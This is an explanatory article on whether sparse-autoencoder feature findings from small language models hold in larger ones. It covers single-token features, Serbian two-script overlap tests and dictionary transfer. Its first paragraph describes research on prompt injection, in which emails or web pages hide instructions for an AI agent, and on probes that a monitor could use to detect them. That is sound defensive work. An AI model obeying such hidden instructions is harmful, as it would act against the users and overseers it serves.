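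Some tasks need both kinds of feature. Luo and colleagues studied prompt injection, in which an email or web page contains hidden instructions for an AI agent. They ran Gemma-2-2B on records of such attacks and trained a probe to detect the injected text where it ended. At that point, features with short memories and those from ordinary dictionaries gave the clearest signal. Up to 350 tokens later, their accuracy had fallen towards chance, while features with long memories retained some of the signal. A monitor could use token-level features to detect the instruction when it appears and longer-lasting ones to keep track of it until the agent acts.

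## Do findings from small models carry over to larger ones?

Most published feature dictionaries come from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, some from models trained on stories with fewer than 100 million. Researchers hope their findings also hold for the much larger models behind commercial chatbots. The weaknesses of sparse autoencoders seem to carry over fairly well, but feature counts and the layers where features appear often don't, partly because the vocabulary and the feature dictionary change along with the model.

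### What changes along with size

A larger model usually has more layers, longer activation vectors and more varied training text, and often a different tokenizer. The embedding table also takes up a smaller share of the parameters, falling from about 57% in the TinyStories model with 68 million parameters to 31% in GPT-2 small and 10% in Gemma-2-9B. That TinyStories model is usually described as having 33 million parameters because that count leaves out the embeddings. Finke and colleagues advise counting every parameter, since mixing the two conventions has caused misunderstandings.

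The dictionary's width is the researcher's choice, so it needn't grow with either the model or the vocabulary. The table shows the dictionaries that Cho and colleagues compared. The last column divides the width by the number of tokens in the vocabulary:

| Model | Layers | Numbers per activation | Tokens in vocabulary | Dictionary width | Features per vocabulary item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 768 | 50,257 | 24,576 | 0.49 |
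| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 2,304 | about 256,000 | 16,384 | 0.06 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 3,584 | about 256,000 | 16,384 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 4,096 | 128,256 | 32,768 | 0.26 |

None of these dictionaries has enough features to give every token its own, and Gemma's have the fewest relative to vocabulary size. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a much larger dictionary, with 16 million features, on GPT-4. GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, so that is roughly 160 features per token.

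### The fall in single-token features

Cho and colleagues report that single-token features become rarer as models grow. By their test, which looks for features that respond to one whole word much more strongly than to anything else, the prevalence is 1.48% in GPT-2, 0.47% in Gemma-2-2B and 0.14% in Gemma-2-9B. Because these percentages divide a whole model's count by the width of one layer's dictionary, the next table also gives shares of all features, along with results from their second method, based on the direction of each feature:

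| Model | Reported prevalence | Found by activation | Share of all features | Found by direction | Share of all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.48% | 364 | 0.12% | no full count | |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.47% | 77 | 0.018% | 2,626 | 0.62% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.14% | 23 | 0.003% | 3,759 | 0.55% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | near zero | near zero | near zero | 2,872 | 0.27% |

Measured as a share of all features, the drop from GPT-2 to Gemma-2-9B is about 37-fold instead of 11-fold, because the larger models have more layers.

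Model size could explain the fall, if larger models rely more on context and less on individual tokens. But GPT-2's dictionaries also have almost eight times as many features per vocabulary item as Gemma's, so they have more room for features that specialize in one token. The two models also differ in tokenizer, training text, depth and type of dictionary, so comparing them can't separate the effects of these differences.

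Only the comparison between the two Gemma models holds the tokenizer and the dictionary width fixed. That comparison is still imperfect because the larger model's activations have more dimensions, so its dictionary has 4.6 features per dimension, compared with 7.1 for the smaller model.

Even so, this comparison shows that the ratio of features to vocabulary can't fully explain the fall in reported prevalence. From GPT-2 to Gemma-2-2B, the ratio drops almost eightfold and prevalence falls by a factor of 3.1. From Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B, prevalence falls by a factor of 3.4 even though the ratio stays the same.

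The number of features per vocabulary item might still explain part of the drop in prevalence from GPT-2 to Gemma. When Cho and colleagues compared GPT-2 dictionaries of different widths, an eightfold increase in width raised the prevalence from 0.8% to 1.48%, roughly in proportion to the width to the power of 0.3. If prevalence followed the same rule for features per vocabulary item, Gemma's 7.6-fold lower ratio would reduce it by a factor of 7.6^0.3, or about 1.8, compared with the observed factor of 3.1. This estimate is rough because their experiment varied the width and kept the vocabulary the same.

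The fall within Gemma also depends on the method. Measured by direction, the share of single-token features falls only from 0.62% to 0.55%. That method's limit of 1% per layer could hide a large difference, but the activation method misses features that respond nearly as strongly to a second word. Both results would make sense if the larger model still has features that point towards single tokens but respond less exclusively to them.

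The reported fall is steepest in layer 0, from 1.35% in GPT-2 to 0.50% in Gemma-2-2B and 0.01% in Gemma-2-9B. These figures seem to mix the two methods. The 0.50% for Gemma-2-2B corresponds to 82 features, which is exactly the number the direction method finds in layer 0 and more than the 77 the activation method finds in the entire model. The direction method finds 76 features, or 0.46%, in layer 0 of Gemma-2-9B, so by that method the two Gemma models are almost the same in this layer.

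Cho and colleagues also fitted a curve to the three reported percentages. On that curve, the prevalence falls to about a third when the number of parameters increases tenfold. They warn that three points can't establish the shape of the trend, and the differences between the models are another reason not to extend it to larger ones.

### Llama as a test of the ratio

The activation method finds almost no single-token features in Llama-3.1-8B, although its dictionaries have 0.26 features per vocabulary item, four times as many as Gemma's. If this ratio determined how common single-token features are, Llama would fall between Gemma and GPT-2.

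A feature passes the test only if its gap ratio is at least 0.3. Gap ratios reach 0.76 in Gemma's dictionaries but only 0.17 in Llama's, so the test rejects practically every Llama feature, whatever the feature responds to. Cho and colleagues attribute this result to the conversion of Llama's dictionaries from one activation function to another, which changed the activation values. If they are right, the result is not strong evidence against the ratio.

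The direction method finds such features in Llama. All 2,872 of them are active on their token at least once in the test text, and removing one lowers its token's logit in 88% of cases. They make up a smaller share of all features than in Gemma, even though Llama's ratio is higher. This is evidence against the ratio explanation, but only modest evidence, because the two models also differ in their training and dictionaries.

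Model size alone doesn't determine where single-token features appear. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B are similar in size, but measured by direction, 60% of Llama's single-token features are in the first six layers, compared with 20% of Gemma's. Even within one model, the location depends on the dictionaries. In Gemma-3-1B, the layer with the most single-token features is layer 0 in one family of dictionaries and layer 8 in another.

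### The same sentence in two alphabets

Single-token features depend on the vocabulary by definition, so counting them can't show whether other features do too. One way to test this is to change a text's tokens while keeping its meaning. This is possible in Serbian, which is written in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. A fixed rule converts one alphabet into the other without loss, and the tokenizer produces completely different tokens for the two versions of a word.

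In *One Language, Two Scripts*, Karne (March 2026) compared the features that are active on Serbian text in Latin and Cyrillic script in five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Karne used 30 sets of three short sentences (an original, a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence), each written in English and in both Serbian scripts. The study examined three or four layers of each model with dictionaries of 65,536 features and recorded which features were active at the last token of each sentence.

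The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two sets of active features:

- J = features active in both sentences / features active in at least one of them

Suppose that the Latin version of a sentence activates 50 features, the Cyrillic version activates 45, and 35 features are active in both. Then 50 + 45 − 35 = 60 features are active in at least one version, and the Jaccard similarity is J = 35/60 ≈ 0.58.

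Karne found the same average, 0.58, for identical sentences in the two alphabets. Unrelated sentences in different alphabets scored 0.28. If two sentences activate equally many features, a score of 0.58 means that they share about 73% of them, and 0.28 means about 44%. Many features therefore respond to something that stays the same when all the tokens change.

The results vary a lot with the size of the model. The table averages the two alphabets where Karne gives both:

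| Comparison | 270M | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sentence, other alphabet | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Paraphrase, same alphabet | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Unrelated sentence, other alphabet | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 |

In the smallest model, which has 270 million parameters, changing the alphabet alters the active features more than rewording the sentence does, but in the three largest models, rewording alters them more. Someone who studied only the smallest model might therefore have concluded that features follow spelling more than wording, the opposite of what they might have concluded from the largest.

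The difference between identical and unrelated sentences grows from 0.08 to 0.44. More than half of this growth comes from a drop in the score for unrelated sentences. In the smallest model, almost any two Serbian sentences activate many of the same features, so its score of 0.50 for identical sentences is much weaker evidence of shared meaning than it appears.

This experiment tests the effect of size better than the comparison of GPT-2 with Gemma does, because it covers a hundredfold range of sizes within one model family and uses dictionaries of the same width throughout. The models still differ in their layers and activation vectors, and in how much each dictionary has to represent.

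### What the last token can show

The last token of a sentence is often a full stop, which is the same token in both alphabets. Karne doesn't say whether the sentences in the 30 sets end with one. If they do, any feature that responds to full stops would be active on both versions and raise their overlap, even though the words have no tokens in common.

The unrelated sentences partly control for this effect. They would also end in a full stop, so those features would raise the baseline too. A shared full stop alone therefore can't explain the difference between 0.58 and 0.28, but it could still make the 0.58 misleading.

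Suppose that every sentence activates 50 features at its last token, and that 20 of these respond to the full stop. Two unrelated sentences share only those 20, so J = 20/80 = 0.25. The two versions of one sentence share another 16 that reflect its content, so J = 36/64 = 0.56. Without the full-stop features, J for the two versions would be 16/44 = 0.36. In this invented case, the content affects the features, but 14 of each version's 30 content features, almost half, still change with the alphabet.

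The baseline also doesn't control for details that the two versions share with each other but not with an unrelated sentence. If the original is a question and the unrelated sentence is a statement, only the two versions of the original end in a question mark token. Numbers also look the same in both alphabets, and attention can carry information about them to the end of the sentence. A stricter test would pair the original with unrelated sentences that have the same final punctuation and numbers, or read the features at the last word instead of the punctuation.

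Karne found almost no correlation (0.06) between the overlap and the two versions' difference in token count. This rules out a simple effect of length, but the test can't detect an effect of changing the tokens themselves, since the tokens change in every pair.

### A larger test

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) repeated the experiment with 300 professionally translated sentences and had the paraphrases checked by native speakers, who corrected 29% of the Serbian ones. The original study used machine translation checked by a language model, so some of its paraphrases may have been faulty too. Such errors wouldn't affect the comparison between alphabets, because the conversion between them is exact.

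In Gemma-3-27B, the overlap between the two versions of a Serbian sentence averaged 0.73 across all layers, higher than in the first study. The dictionaries were narrower, with 16,384 features, and had fewer features active at once. When Karne used dictionaries with 262,000 features, all the scores fell but their order stayed the same, so the exact overlap depends partly on the dictionary.

The example sentences in this data set end in full stops, so the earlier concern about a shared full stop applies here too. Karne also tried averaging over all tokens, which gives the final token much less weight. The comparisons stayed in the same order, but the results varied erratically between layers and were harder to separate from the baselines. The shared full stop is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, though how much it contributes is unknown.

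The strongest evidence that features can reflect meaning comes from comparing English sentences with Russian paraphrases, which differ in alphabet and wording. These pairs scored 0.39 on average and 0.57 in the best layer, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences.

The same pattern appeared in Llama-3.1-8B, although the two versions of a Serbian sentence scored only 0.48 there. Llama also differs in its tokenizer, training and dictionaries, so its smaller size is only one possible reason for the lower score.

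### Features that still depend on the alphabet

Even when the overlap between two sentences is high, individual features may be inactive more often in one alphabet than in the other. Karne selected features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose automated labels described content rather than spelling. In layer 53 of Gemma-3-27B, these features were inactive on 7% of English paraphrases, 26% of the Serbian sentences in Latin letters and 35% of the same sentences in Cyrillic. In layer 16, the rates for the two alphabets differed by less than one percentage point.

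Karne suggests that Serbian Cyrillic does worst because it is the rarest of these forms in training text. Tokenization could also contribute, since Gemma's tokenizer uses 2.3 tokens per word for Serbian Cyrillic and 2.0 for Serbian Latin. The two causes are hard to separate because a tokenizer splits words more often when they are rare in the text used to build it.

Some of the failures come from inaccurate labels. Karne examined 60 of them by hand and found the labeled concept at least partly present in only 58% of the sentences. The 1-billion and 12-billion-parameter Gemma models showed the same order of failures, so this weakness seems to carry over between sizes.

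*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the Serbian results. The researchers looked for features that are active mainly on one language, then converted text in languages such as Hindi into Latin letters. The features for the original and converted text overlapped little, with a Jaccard index mostly below 0.3, and the converted text didn't activate the features for English either. Verma and colleagues report that the separation persists in models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, which understand converted text better than the small ones do.

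The two sets of results can both be right because they concern different features. Karne compared all the features active on a sentence, while Verma and colleagues kept only those that identify a language. A model writing Hindi has to choose tokens in the right script, so a feature that supports this choice should depend on the script. Also, automatically converted Hindi is probably rare in training text, but Serbian in Latin letters is common. Whether features depend on tokenization can therefore vary even within one model.

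### Findings that should transfer

A finding is more likely to hold in larger models if its cause doesn't depend on size. Feature absorption is a good example, since it occurs in a story model, in Gemma-2-2B and in artificial data. Dictionaries trained the same way on much larger models should have the same gaps, though they may be more or less common.

Failures under easy conditions in a small model should also carry over to larger ones. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a five-layer story model whose correct dictionary is known. Each MLP activates only eight of its 8,192 neurons at each token, and its output is the sum of eight known vectors. A sparse autoencoder with 8,192 features, eight of them active at a time, could in principle recover these vectors exactly, but on average the closest learned direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.47 to the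 true one. A transcoder reached 0.71.

The autoencoder failed even though the model was built to have exactly the structure that autoencoders assume, so ordinary large models are probably no easier. Successes in the same model are less informative about larger ones. For example, 11 neurons are enough to reproduce 95% of the probability that the model gives to "eat" in a sentence about a hungry boy, but that may be because the model and its stories are so simple.

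A dictionary of features learned from a small model can also help train one for a larger model. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, learned to convert a small model's activations into a larger model's by multiplying by a matrix and adding a vector. They used this map to turn the small model's dictionary into a starting point for the larger model's, which cut the compute needed for training by up to half. This would probably not work unless the two models represented many things in similar ways. However, features for meaning transferred noticeably differently from features for the structure of text, so a particular feature may not transfer even when the method works well on average.

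The direction of an effect may also carry over more reliably than its size. *ScopeSAE* (2026) tested a new kind of dictionary on four models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. All four predicted text slightly better from the dictionary's reconstruction than from the original activations, but the improvement was larger in the smaller models.

A method can stop working as models grow. In a one-layer model, explanation scores clearly separated a trained network from a random one, but in the largest Pythia models the two networks' scores overlapped. Anyone who relies on these scores should repeat the comparison at the model size they want to study.

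### Findings to check again

Feature counts have to be measured again in each model, since they depend on the vocabulary, the dictionary and the detection method. Claims about layers also have to be checked in each model. The main directions in Gemma-2-2B's dictionaries change sharply between layers 0 and 1, with an overlap of 0.23, as they do in GPT-2. But GPT-2's directions are stable after that, while Gemma's keep changing, with an overlap between 0.3 and 0.5 for the next few layers and about 0.5 on average in later ones.

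A feature in a small model may have no counterpart in a larger one. Cho and colleagues found a Gemma feature with a similar automated label for only 87 of GPT-2's 364 single-token features (24%). The rate was 33% for proper nouns and 14% for function words. They matched features only by the wording of their labels, so two features for different first names could count as a match. They found no overlap in the tokens themselves.

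The share of abstract features is the riskiest number to extrapolate from a small model, because a small model may not be able to represent the abstractions. Korznikov and colleagues state this limit for their own model, whose neurons specialize in surface patterns of grammar, characters' states and simple storytelling conventions, while abstract reasoning, world knowledge and long-range connections "lie outside what this scale can represent". If a dictionary for such a model contains no reasoning features, the model itself may lack them.

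The difference is visible even among story models. Finke and colleagues trained probes to identify each story's topic, theme, style and narrative features from a model's activations. In the smallest model, with 1.25 million parameters, the probes often reached only half of the best accuracy. In a 35-million-parameter model with random weights, they still reached about 40% of the best accuracy. Much of what the probes found in the smallest model may therefore have come from the words of the story rather than from anything the model had learned.

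Story models are limited as evidence about tokenizers too. Finke and colleagues tested their small vocabulary only on their own stories. They note that they can't fully separate the effect of the tokenizer from that of the training text because they didn't build a matching vocabulary for TinyStories. They also didn't train their own BPE tokenizer for a one-to-one comparison.

Some findings about story models can't transfer. For example, TinyModel can have a feature for the UNK token, but GPT-2 can't, because its vocabulary doesn't include that token.
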